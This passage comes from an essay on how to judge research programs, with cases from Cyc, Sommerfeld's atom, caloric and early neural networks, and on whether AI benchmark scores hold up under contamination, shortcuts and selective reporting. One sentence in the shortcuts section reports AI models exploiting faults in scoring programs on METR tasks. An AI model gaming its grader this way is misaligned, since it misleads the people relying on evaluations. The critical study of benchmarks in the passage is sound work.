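Lenat set out to test this in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. His project, Cyc, was to hold the everyday knowledge that encyclopedias leave out because every reader has it, for example that a person who has died stays dead, or that a glass of water has to be carried upright. The entries were in formal logic so that an inference engine could combine them. Lenat expected people to write the first part by hand, until the system contained enough to learn most of the rest by reading ordinary text. He hoped to reach that point in the mid-1990s.

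In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need about 250,000 rules. Three decades later it had roughly 25 million rules and facts. The two numbers are not quite comparable, since many later entries were simple facts, but the task was clearly far larger than he had expected. Estimates of the total effort run to about 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Lenat's company, Cycorp, sold applications to hospitals, businesses and government agencies. He worked on the project until his death in 2023, but Cyc never reached the stage where it could learn mainly by reading.

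Outsiders had few chances to check what Cyc could do, because Cycorp seldom entered it in the shared tests that other AI researchers used. In 1994 the Stanford computer scientist Vaughan Pratt brought a list of everyday questions to a demonstration. The prepared examples worked, but Pratt was able to try only a few of his own questions, and Cyc lacked the knowledge to answer most of them.

Cyc's developers had predicted when the turning point would come and how large the system would be by then. Cyc ran nearly thirty years past that date and grew to about a hundred times that size without the predicted change. A supporter could still say that the turning point lay a little further on, and no amount of failure can refute that. But the failed forecast is much stronger evidence against the method than XCON's upkeep, because Cyc was an attempt to reach the larger goal itself.

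Dreyfus was right that adding rules by hand would not lead to common sense, and that success in a narrow field was poor evidence that it would. But he underestimated how well rules could work within such a field. Feigenbaum was right that the earlier programs lacked knowledge. Today's large language models, which come from the rival program of neural networks, contain an enormous amount of knowledge and would mention fluids for a patient with cholera. But they learned it from ordinary text and store it in billions of numbers that no expert could have written down.

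## How often these tests mislead

Someone who relies on these tests may trust a program whose central idea is false, or give up on one that would later have succeeded. Good scientists have made both mistakes on good evidence. Several false theories have passed even the test of novel prediction, which philosophers usually regard as the most demanding.

### Sommerfeld's formula

Hot hydrogen gives off light only at certain frequencies. In 1913 Niels Bohr explained these frequencies by assuming that the atom's one electron circles the nucleus in one of a series of allowed orbits, numbered n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. When the electron drops to a lower orbit, the atom gives off light whose frequency is proportional to the energy lost. But Albert Michelson had found in 1887 that some of hydrogen's spectral lines consist of two or more lines very close together. Bohr's model could not explain this *fine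 structure*.

In 1916 Arnold Sommerfeld allowed the orbits to be ellipses and took account of relativity, which makes a fast electron behave as if it were heavier. To a good approximation, his allowed energies are

E = −(13.6 × Z² / n²) × [1 + (α²Z² / n²) × (n/k − 3/4)] electron volts

Z is the number of protons in the nucleus, α is a known constant of about 1/137, and k is a whole number from 1 to n that sets the shape of the ellipse. Leaving out the α² term gives Bohr's energies. For hydrogen at n = 2, k can be 1 or 2, and the two energies differ by about one part in 75,000. For ionized helium, which also has one electron but two protons, the formula predicts an energy difference sixteen times as large. The spectroscopist Friedrich Paschen confirmed this prediction that year by measuring ionized helium.

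Physicists now think that electrons have no orbits, and that the fine structure depends on *spin*, a property of the electron that nobody had proposed in 1916. Paul Dirac published an equation in 1928 that includes spin and treats the electron as a wave. *The "Sommerfeld Puzzle" and Its Extensions* (Suslov, 2024) recounts that two physicists solved the equation for hydrogen that same year and got exactly Sommerfeld's formula. Physicists still use the formula, with small later corrections.

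The usual explanation is that Sommerfeld made two mistakes that cancel, ignoring both the wave nature of the electron and its spin. Erwin Schrödinger corrected only the first. In his version, the values of k at n = 2 are ½ and 1½ instead of 1 and 2, so n/k takes the values 4 and 4/3 instead of 2 and 1, and the gap between them grows from 1 to 8/3. *Old Quantum Mechanics by Bohr and Sommerfeld from a Modern Perspective* (2025) gives the same excess over the measured splitting. Schrödinger's version therefore made a much worse prediction than Sommerfeld's, although it was closer to the truth. Schrödinger withdrew his paper. Adding spin shifts the values of k by another half and restores 1 and 2.

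Physicists of the time had good reason to believe Sommerfeld. Vickers (2018), in *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge to Scientific Realism*, points out that the match with experiment was never quite perfect. The formula gives energies, and to predict spectral lines physicists also had to assume which jumps between them occur. They tried six versions of the theory between 1916 and 1926, and each got something wrong. Most thought the successes far outweighed these errors, and in February 1925 Werner Heisenberg wrote that the hydrogen atom was "in good shape". But the wider theory failed for ordinary helium, which has two electrons, and for every heavier element. A physicist who asked whether the success transferred to other atoms would have seen that the theory was in trouble years before Dirac.

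Paul Drude's theory of metals was similarly lucky. In 1900 he treated the electrons in a metal as a gas of tiny balls and explained why metals that conduct electricity well also conduct heat well. The ratio of thermal to electrical conductivity, divided by the temperature, is nearly the same for all metals, at about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ in standard units. Drude's assumptions give 1.1 × 10⁻⁸. The result depends on the square of the electrons' speed multiplied by their capacity to store heat. According to *Two Wrongs Make One Right* (Pizzochero, 2025), Drude's value for the squared speed was about 100 times too small at room temperature, and his value for the heat capacity was about 100 times too large. Correcting only one would have put the answer off by a factor of about 100. Drude's result was much less precise than Sommerfeld's, though, and agreement to within roughly a factor of two is weaker evidence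 for a theory.

### Phlogiston and the speed of sound

Eighteenth-century chemists thought metals contained phlogiston. They believed that heating a metal in air drove off the phlogiston and left a powder, the *calx*. According to a reference article from EBSCO, they considered charcoal rich in phlogiston, so heating the calx with it was supposed to put the phlogiston back and restore the metal.

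Joseph Priestley came to believe that "inflammable air", now called hydrogen, was phlogiston itself. If so, a calx heated in this gas should absorb it and turn into metal. In 1782 he used a burning lens to heat lead calx in inflammable air. The gas disappeared and lead appeared, as he had predicted. But the calx was lead oxide, and the hydrogen had removed its oxygen to form water. Priestley had trapped the gas over water, so he did not notice the extra water and thought the calx had absorbed the gas.

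Weighing the lead would have given a better warning than this experiment did. A hundred grams of lead yields about 108 grams of calx, which is odd if the lead has lost phlogiston. Chemists knew about the extra weight, and some kept the phlogiston theory anyway. *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* argues that the move to Antoine Lavoisier's rival theory was slower and less unanimous than many historians have supposed.

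Pierre-Simon Laplace used another nonexistent substance to correct Newton's figure for the speed of sound. The speed depends on how strongly air resists compression:

speed = √(stiffness / density)

Newton assumed that air stays at the same temperature when a sound wave squeezes it. A 1% squeeze then raises the pressure by 1%, so the air's stiffness equals its pressure. With modern values for air at 0 °C, this gives a speed of √(101,325 / 1.293), or about 280 meters per second. The true speed is 331 meters per second. Newton's own data gave 979 feet (298 meters) per second, which *On the formation and propagation of pulses in ether* (2021) describes as about 15% too low.

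Laplace thought that heat was a fluid, caloric, and that some of it lay hidden among the particles of air. Squeezing the air would force this caloric out and warm the air. Since a sound wave squeezes air too quickly for the heat to escape, the warmed air pushes back harder, and a 1% squeeze raises the pressure by about 1.4%. The figure of 1.4 is a ratio that experimenters can measure. It is the heat needed to warm air by one degree when the air is free to expand, divided by the heat needed when its volume is fixed. Laplace's rule, as *On the velocity of sound in water* (2017) reports, was to multiply Newton's speed by the square root of this ratio:

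280 × √1.4 ≈ 331 meters per second

Laplace had less accurate values, so his result agreed less closely with measurement. Sadi Carnot, who also reasoned from caloric, calculated the ratio of air's specific heats as 1 + 116/267, or about 1.43, according to *A critique of Sadi Carnot's work* (2013). Although caloric does not exist, that ratio would put the speed of sound at 335 meters per second, still very close to the measured value.

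### Which assumptions did the work?

Cases like these have led many scientific realists, who take a theory's success as a sign of its truth, to adopt *selective realism*, which credits only the parts of a theory that produced the success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* describes several versions. John Worrall thinks the mathematical structure is what survives. Stathis Psillos credits the assumptions that scientists needed to derive the successful predictions. Vickers adds that an assumption deserves no credit if a weaker claim that follows from it would have been enough.

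Laplace's calculation is a good test case. He needed to assume that squeezing air warms it, that sound waves squeeze it too quickly for the heat to escape, and that the measured ratio determines how much the pressure rises. All three assumptions are still part of physics, and none requires heat to be a fluid. *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents* (2022) objects that beliefs about caloric as a material substance were central to the theory's successes. This is historically fair, because hidden caloric was Laplace's reason for expecting the air to warm. But his calculation works just as well without caloric, which is all Vickers's rule requires.

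Kyle Stanford (2003) argues in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism* that realists today can pick out the right parts of an old theory because they know which parts survived, but that scientists at the time often could not. For example, Psillos argues that nineteenth-century physicists did not need the aether to be a mechanical medium to explain light, but those physicists, including James Clerk Maxwell, had considered that possibility and rejected it.

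Psillos replies that scientists can trace a theory's success to its source without knowing what will replace it. Einstein knew that Newton's law of gravitation accounted for 531 arcseconds per century of the shift in Mercury's orbit, whatever explained the rest. Laplace's case supports Psillos too. In 1783 Laplace and Lavoisier described heat both as a fluid and as the motion of particles, and declined to choose between them. A careful reader in the 1820s could therefore have accepted Laplace's result for the speed of sound and stayed neutral about caloric.

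With Sommerfeld, Stanford's objection is much stronger. In *Historical Magic in Old Quantum Theory?*, Vickers judged it "almost certainly impossible" to explain the fine-structure success by the truth of Sommerfeld's assumptions. He later changed his mind and argued that the theory had enough of the right mathematical structure to explain it. Suslov's mathematics gives this some support. Sommerfeld's rules for choosing orbits follow from modern wave equations as an approximation, and for an electron attracted by a single nucleus the approximation happens to give the exact energies. Suslov still calls the agreement a coincidence. Either way, nobody could have worked this out in 1916, before the wave equations existed.

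Selective realism is therefore more useful to historians than to someone judging a current theory. That person can still use it to ask how much of the theory a successful prediction needs.

### Neural networks from 1969 to 2012

The opposite mistake is to abandon a sound program. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built the *perceptron*, a simple neural network that learned to sort patterns into two classes. It multiplies each input by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. In 1958 the US Navy, which was paying for the work, told reporters that it expected such a machine to eventually walk, talk and be conscious of its existence.

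Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in *Perceptrons* (1969) that a network with a single layer of adjustable weights cannot learn some very simple tasks, such as answering "yes" only when exactly one of two inputs is on. The network adds up the weights, w₁ and w₂, of whichever inputs are on and answers "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold t. With both inputs off, the total is zero and the answer must be "no", so t cannot be negative. With only one input on, the answer must be "yes", so w₁ and w₂ must each exceed t. But then w₁ + w₂ also exceeds t, and the network wrongly answers "yes" when both inputs are on.

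A second layer of weights removes this limit. But researchers had no good general method for training several layers, and Minsky and Papert suspected that more layers would not help much. Most AI researchers moved to programs built from written rules. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized a training method for networks with several layers, and in the 1990s banks used neural networks to read handwritten checks. Yet the networks did poorly on photographs of ordinary objects, and by about 2000 many researchers preferred newer methods that were easier to train.

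In 2012 Hinton and two of his students entered a neural network in an annual contest to identify objects in photographs. With five guesses per picture, it missed the right object 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. The training method was essentially the one from 1986. The main differences were 1.2 million labeled photographs and graphics processors fast enough to train on them.

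Counting adjustable parameters would have given the wrong answer here. The network had about 60 million of them, or 50 for each training photograph, so a good fit to those photographs meant very little. Other researchers were impressed instead by its score on photographs it had not been trained on.

### Continental drift before the sea-floor evidence

Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined. Their coastlines fit together, and matching rocks and fossils lie on opposite sides of the Atlantic. But the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys showed that Wegener's proposed forces were far too weak to move a continent. Wegener also hoped to measure the drift directly, and he calculated from old longitude readings that Greenland was moving west by more than ten meters a year. The real figure is a few centimeters at most, far too little for his instruments to detect.

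The decisive evidence that continents move came from the sea floor. Cooling lava records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field, which reverses at irregular intervals. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews reasoned that if new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outward, the rock on both sides of a ridge should carry the same pattern of magnetic stripes. At 2 centimeters a year, rock that recorded the last reversal, about 780,000 years ago, would now be some 16 kilometers from the ridge. By 1966 surveys had found the matching stripes, and most geologists soon accepted the idea.

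Geologists who believed in fixed continents did plenty of good work. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argues that they succeeded only on questions where continental movement made no difference. Rossetter (2018), in *Realism on the rocks*, doubts this. In the 1780s James Hutton correctly predicted that geologists would find steeply tilted layers of rock beneath flatter, younger ones, and continental movement very plausibly affects how these form. Hutton also predicted veins of granite running into the surrounding rock, and found them in the Scottish Highlands in 1785. His theory was that God had designed the Earth to keep renewing its soil so that people could live on it.

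### Stagnant programs

Lakatos had only two labels, progressive and degenerating, and neither suits a program that is waiting for better instruments. Branahl (2024), in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, proposes a third label, *stagnant*, for a program that meets four conditions:

- It has gone so long without experimental success that its own members see a problem.
- No rival program is making progress.
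- The obstacle is an outside limit, such as cost or technology, and not a mistake in the theory.
- The question is important enough to keep working on.

Branahl's examples come from fundamental physics. Today's particle colliders reach about 10⁴ gigaelectronvolts, while some proposed particles would appear only near 10¹⁵ gigaelectronvolts. A theory about those particles could be correct and still go untested for centuries.

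Neural networks in 2000 fit the third condition rather well, since they were short of data and computing power. But they failed the second, because rival methods were improving. Under Branahl's rules they would have counted as degenerating, twelve years before they overtook those rivals. The third condition is also difficult to apply while a program is stuck, because supporters of almost any failing program can blame a lack of money or equipment, and only some are right.

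### Judging in advance

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2026 that it is "almost impossible" to tell beforehand which research programs are progressive. He compares two uses of the same method. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet must be, and astronomers found Neptune there in 1846. When Mercury strayed, astronomers looked for another unseen planet, which they called Vulcan, but there was none. Astronomers could not have known from the method alone which search would succeed.

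Patel's other good example is William Prout's 1815 proposal that the atomic weights of all elements are whole numbers. Chlorine's weight was about 35.5, and more careful measurement gave 35.46, which made the proposal look worse. Prout's supporters blamed impurities. Nearly a century later, scientists discovered that chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37, in a ratio of about three to one. The average is about 35.5, so Prout had been close to the truth.

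These cases show that nobody can reliably predict a program's future, but it goes too far to call every judgment made in advance "almost impossible." Patel himself allows that astronomers had one good reason to prefer Copernicus's system in 1543, even though he considers it less accurate than Ptolemy's (for the outer planets it was usually more accurate). It is also much easier to judge whether a program has reached its goal than whether it ever will. An assayer in 1500, for example, could confidently say that a sample was not gold.

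### The missing base rate

Alchemy, epicycle astronomy, early machine translation and expert systems are in this history because something went wrong with them, so they cannot show how often programs go wrong. Finding that out would require a list of programs chosen by someone who did not know how they ended.

The same problem affects Laudan's list of successful false theories. The philosopher Peter Lewis showed why with a calculation that applies to any test. Suppose that every true theory succeeds, that only 5% of false ones do, and that 1 theory in 50 is true. Among 1,000 theories, all 20 true ones and 49 of the 980 false ones are successful. Only 29% of the successful theories are true, even though success is quite a good test of truth. If half of all theories were true, 95% of the successful ones would be true.

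To avoid hand-picked examples, Moti Mizrahi collected 124 theories and chose 40 at random. Scientists still accepted 72% of the 40, had abandoned 15% and were debating 12%. This is a better sample than Laudan's, but accepted theories can be false. Sommerfeld's theory would have counted as accepted in 1920. Collections of theories probably also favor the ones that survived.

Vickers thinks that radically false theories rarely make accurate predictions (*The misleading evidence that fooled scientists for decades*, 2018). In one of his examples, Johann Friedrich Meckel believed that humans develop through the stages of lower animals, and in 1811 he correctly predicted from this that human embryos would have slits like a fish's gills. Vickers has collected about twenty such cases. He is probably right that they are rare, but nobody has counted the false theories that predicted nothing correctly,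 so the rate is unknown.

### The tests compared

The table applies the six tests to seven programs, using only what people could have known at the date given. "For" means the evidence favored the program, and "against" means it did not. "Wrong" marks a result that later events contradicted. Builders' failed forecasts count as failed predictions.

| Program and date | Did it succeed later? | Direct test | Parameters | Unselected material | Cost of gains | Transfer | Novel predictions |
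|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-making by chemistry, 1600 | No | Against | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Against | Unknown |
| Earth-centered astronomy as a description of the heavens, 1550 | No | Unknown | Against | For (wrong) | Unknown | Against | Unknown |
| Rule-based translation, 1966 | No | Against | Against | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| Hand-written rules as a route to general intelligence, 1995 | No | Against | For (wrong) | Mixed | Against | Against | Against |
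| Sommerfeld's atom, 1924 | No | Unknown | For (wrong) | For (wrong) | Unknown | Against | For (wrong) |
| Neural networks for recognizing objects, 2005 | Yes | Against (wrong) | Against (wrong) | For | Unknown | Against (wrong) | Against (wrong) |
| Continental drift, 1930 | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | For | Unknown |

Seven cases are too few for statistics, and anyone who fills in such a table already knows how each story ended. Some entries are also debatable. The following order, from most to least reliable, is therefore a judgment and not a measurement:

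1. *A direct test of the goal* is the best evidence of whether a program has succeeded so far. Its one wrong entry comes from reading "not yet" as "never".
2. *Transfer* gave the right answer in six of the seven cases. It exposed Sommerfeld's theory when novel predictions did not, but it too would have led people to give up on neural networks.
3. *Unselected material* shows whether gains are real within the range of the material. Ptolemy's forecasts and Sommerfeld's ionized helium were real successes, and the mistake was to conclude more from them.
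4. *Novel predictions* are strong evidence when they are precise, but they do not show which part of a theory is right. Failed forecasts are weaker evidence, because supporters of good programs also promise too much.
5. *The cost of each further gain* was right both times anyone could apply it. That is very little evidence, and costs can fall suddenly when a new tool arrives.
6. *The number of adjustable parameters* was wrong in three cases out of five, and a good result on new data outweighs it.

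## Do machine learning scores hold on new questions?

Machine learning is the part of AI in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules that people wrote. It produced the large language models that now score near the top of many tests researchers recently considered very hard. The field has at least three goals, and whether those scores mark progress depends on which goal is meant.

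One is general ability, which ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Another is useful work. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The third is new knowledge, such as a proof or a better battery.

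A score can serve one of these goals and not another. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of solid materials that carry charge inside batteries. A model may predict very accurately how well such materials conduct, which helps a chemist. But finding a new material also means deciding whether conductivity is the property that matters most, making the material, and revising the theory when a measurement disagrees, none of which a prediction score measures. Bisht and colleagues accept that the gap is smaller in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof within seconds.

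### Why funders demanded shared benchmarks

For about three decades, the main US funder of AI, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), had no good way to tell whether its projects were working. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes program managers who lacked the expertise to judge the research, and grantees who kept quiet about one another's failures. The managers instead watched for nervousness and sweating during talks. In 1969 John Pierce, who had chaired ALPAC, compared the appeal of speech recognition to that of schemes for extracting gold from the sea. Apart from one program in the early 1970s, speech recognition received little funding until the mid-1980s.

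In 1985 Allen Sears of DARPA proposed a contest in which every team's program would transcribe the same recordings, which no team had heard before. The team whose program got the most words right would win the grant, and all teams had to share their methods. The first contest, in 1987, had two entries. A statistical program from BBN Technologies, using an approach linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering", narrowly beat a rule-based one from Carnegie Mellon University. The following year, against five more teams, the statistical approach won decisively.

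*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) lists four parts of such a contest: a problem, a standard dataset with part of it set aside for evaluation, a scoring rule and a public ranking. This arrangement prevents builders from choosing their own test examples, as the builders of a translation program did for its demonstration in New York in 1954. Bar-Hillel asked for something similar in 1960, but DARPA could make it a condition of funding.

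### What a hidden test set can establish

A benchmark score is an average over n questions. If a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right answer as 0, then

error on the test = (number of wrong answers) / n

The quantity of interest is the *expected error*, the average over an endless supply of questions from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that together let researchers use the first number as an estimate of the second. The test questions played no part in building the model. They are independent random draws from one source. And there are enough of them. If a model can answer a share p of all such questions, chance typically moves its score by about

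√(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a model would correctly answer 80% of all such questions, the standard error of its score is 4 percentage points on a test of 100 randomly chosen questions and 0.4 points on a test of 10,000.

These conditions justify conclusions only about more questions from the same source. A researcher who wants to conclude that a model can reason, or can read X-rays, has to add the assumption that the questions represent that ability. So a score on a hidden test set can mislead even when it accurately predicts how the model will do on new questions from that source.

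### Contamination

The first condition fails when test questions or their answers get into the training data, which happens easily because language models train on much of the public internet. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI measured the effect on GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, by writing 1,205 new problems of the same style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and the drop tended to be larger for models that gave a high probability to the exact wording of the old ones. The leading models of the time showed almost no drop.

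Outsiders often cannot check for contamination. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) give the example of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI commissioned. OpenAI paid for the work, and the two organizations kept this secret until OpenAI announced a model with a record score in December 2024. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Branford and Kraft think such behavior invalidates the whole idea of evaluation. That seems too strong, since nobody has shown that OpenAI broke its promise, and Epoch withholds some of the problems from the company as a check. But outsiders still have to trust the two organizations, which a hidden test is supposed to make unnecessary.

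Mistakes in a test's official answers can help reveal memorization. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. In 16 of them, the official answer was wrong or physically impossible. Someone who got all the physics right would score about 84%. A model that scored 95% on these questions would probably have seen the official answers or share the question writers' mistakes.

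### Shortcuts

A model can also answer correctly without the ability that the question is supposed to require. *MIRAGE* (2026) trained a small language model on the training questions from ReXVQA, a large set of questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On test questions it had not seen, and still without the X-rays, this model beat all the leading image-reading models in the comparison, some of them about a hundred times larger. It had presumably learned which answers tend to go with which wording.

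The hidden test set accurately estimated how well the model would do on more ReXVQA questions, but it did not measure the ability to read an X-ray. The experiment shows that a high score on ReXVQA is poor evidence of that ability. It does not prove that the larger models ignore the images, and those models presumably had not trained on the wording patterns in this set.

A text-only model is also a useful baseline. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) compares several systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions:

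| System | Sees the image? | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | Yes | 68.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Yes | 65.0% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | Yes | 58.2% |
| MedGemma-27B-text | No | 55.3% |
| Answering "no" every time | No | 52.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | Yes | 47.9% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | Yes | 46.6% |

The best system scored 68.8%, only 13.5 points higher than a model that never saw the X-rays. Two of the image-reading systems scored lower than they would have by answering "no" to every question.

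In software tests, a model can sometimes exploit a fault in the scoring program, as several have done on tasks from the research group METR.

### Selective reporting

A company with several genuine scores can publish the best one. In September 2026 ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the aim. A model plays through a *harness*, the software that passes it the state of the game and returns its moves. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9% in a second harness, the Provider Adapter, where it kept its earlier reasoning from move to move and compressed long histories. OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher score, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article.

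The title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, is only half right. The harness clearly matters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that retaining an earlier model's reasoning and compressing its history tripled its score. But no harness can solve the games without a capable model. The higher score may well be the better estimate of what Astra can do, since people who play the games remember their reasoning between moves. It is misleading when compared with another model's score in the Standard harness. ARC Prize avoided this by publishing both scores.

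Other cases are harder to defend. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, admitted that the published results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit". Branford and Kraft quote him as saying that the team used different models for different benchmarks. *Position* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that undisclosed private tests helped a handful of companies climb public rankings. According to that research, Meta privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good and chance moves each score by about 2 points, the highest score will be about 4 points too high on average.

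### Undefined abilities

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. It is a problem even when the developer is honest and the test is clean. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave any evidence that the test measured the intended ability, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks consisted of complete real-world tasks.

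One of their examples shows how an innocent choice of questions can distort a result. Many researchers test mathematical ability with problems from AIME, an American school competition that does not allow calculators. The problem writers therefore choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score does not predict how a model will handle awkward ones.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" are separate abilities, two reasoning tests should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do, but often they did not. BBQ, a benchmark that is supposed to measure social bias, ranked the models more like the reasoning tests than like other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias test in commercial model releases, so a company could report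 progress on bias when its model had only become better at reasoning.

This is only weak evidence that a single broad ability lies behind most capability scores. One would expect this result if such an ability existed, but the models also ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, and very large models beat very small ones at almost everything, which raises all the correlations.

A benchmark that nobody has validated may still be a good test, although Branford and Kraft conclude that the lack of validation makes many benchmarks largely useless. Researchers can check a benchmark by writing new questions and seeing whether the results change.

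### The ImageNet replication

By 2019, researchers had been comparing their models for years on the same test photographs from ImageNet, the collection used in the contest that a neural network won in 2012. Many people suspected that the models had adapted to those photographs. To check, Benjamin Recht and three colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, collected 10,000 new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran existing models on them.

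Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new photographs, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. A model that scored one point higher on the old photographs scored, on average, about 1.1 points higher on the new ones. By the method used earlier for school tests, which compares gains rather than final scores, none of the improvement was specific to the original photographs. Years of competition on one test set had produced real gains on that kind of photograph.

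The drop in scores was partly an artifact of how the Berkeley team chose the new photographs. The team matched them to the old ones by how reliably people recognized the objects, but it had only noisy estimates of this, so the new photographs were slightly harder. In 2020 another group corrected for the noise, which explained all but about 3.6 points of a typical 11.7-point drop.

A replication of this kind tests whether gains extend to new photographs from the same sources. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that people also use ImageNet to draw conclusions about other image collections and about image classification in general, and those conclusions need further evidence.

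### Humanity's First Exam

Among tests that vary their questions, the one in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) is probably the most informative about the newest models. Its 544 questions are easy for people. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variations that change such things as the wording, the objects or the layout.

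The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and each succeeded at least once in every family of question variations. But when Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and all the variations in a family, the five averaged 85.8%. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. For the weakest of the 18, the gap between succeeding once and succeeding consistently was 80 points.

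Some drop is unavoidable, because a model that answers 97% of questions correctly, with random errors, will get four in a row right only 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% of the time. The lower figure is therefore not evidence that the models had memorized particular questions. The drop still matters to anyone who wants to leave a model unsupervised, since at a 4% error rate per step, a twenty-step process would go wrong more often than not.

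The exam also exaggerates how often models would fail on a random sample of easy questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models available in the spring of 2026 had got it wrong at least once in four tries. They were selecting for failures rather than successes, the reverse of the 1954 demonstration.

Most of the wrong answers (73%) involved visual perception. Giving a model more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. Both findings fit the X-ray results and suggest that scores on image questions deserve more suspicion than scores on text questions.

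### Tests built to resist memorization

Because contamination and shortcuts are well-known problems, several groups have built tests that should be difficult to pass without the ability being tested. FrontierMath uses unpublished problems, including research-level ones in its hardest level, Tier 4. The ARC-AGI series, which the researcher François Chollet devised, relies on novelty. In its first two versions, every puzzle has a different rule. The solver sees a few pairs of colored grids and has to infer the rule that turns one grid of a pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid.

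Models' scores on these tests have risen very quickly. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved. The ARC-AGI-2 figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

| Test | Earlier best score | Recent best score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6%, on a revised version (September 2026) |
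| ARC-AGI-2, competition on hidden puzzles | 24.03% (2025) | 91.25% (December 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter | 99.9% (September 2026) | 100% (November 2026) |

Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 about six months after the test was released. It also needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels, which is relevant because ARC Prize's definition mentions efficiency. Another test, SimpleBench, uses trick questions that require everyday common sense, and nine people averaged 83.7% on it. The SimpleBench team used to state on its website that this was better than every model tested, but has since crossed that sentence out.

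Memorized answers cannot explain the ARC-AGI-2 result, because the competition puzzles were hidden and the systems ran without internet access. But a system can be good at new puzzles of one type and at nothing else. Two systems that could not hold a conversation or write a letter still solved some of the public ARC-AGI puzzles. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network that Vakde trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It solved 44% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, more than many large language models, and 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of computing per puzzle.

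The same score can therefore mean different things. Yi-Chia Chen's system won the ARC-AGI-2 competition with 91.25%, but the contest covered only one kind of puzzle, so the win is much stronger evidence about those puzzles than about anything else. GPT-6 Astra does well on ARC-AGI-3, FrontierMath and many other tests that different people built for different purposes, which specialization in one type of question cannot easily explain. Even so, a model with a perfect score can fail elsewhere. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that users were complaining of faults in GPT-6.2 Astra in the same month that it became the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

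### How much of the gain is specific to tests

Memorization of particular questions probably accounts for only a small part of the leading models' recent gains. Scores on fresh questions fell by at most 8 points for school arithmetic and 14 for ImageNet, and most of the ImageNet drop came from harder photographs. Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-2 rose by about 93 and 67 points, so even a 14-point drop would leave most of either gain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found a small gap between heavily optimized benchmarks and others, which supports the same conclusion. The conclusion is less certain for smaller and less well-known models, which showed the largest drops in the arithmetic study.

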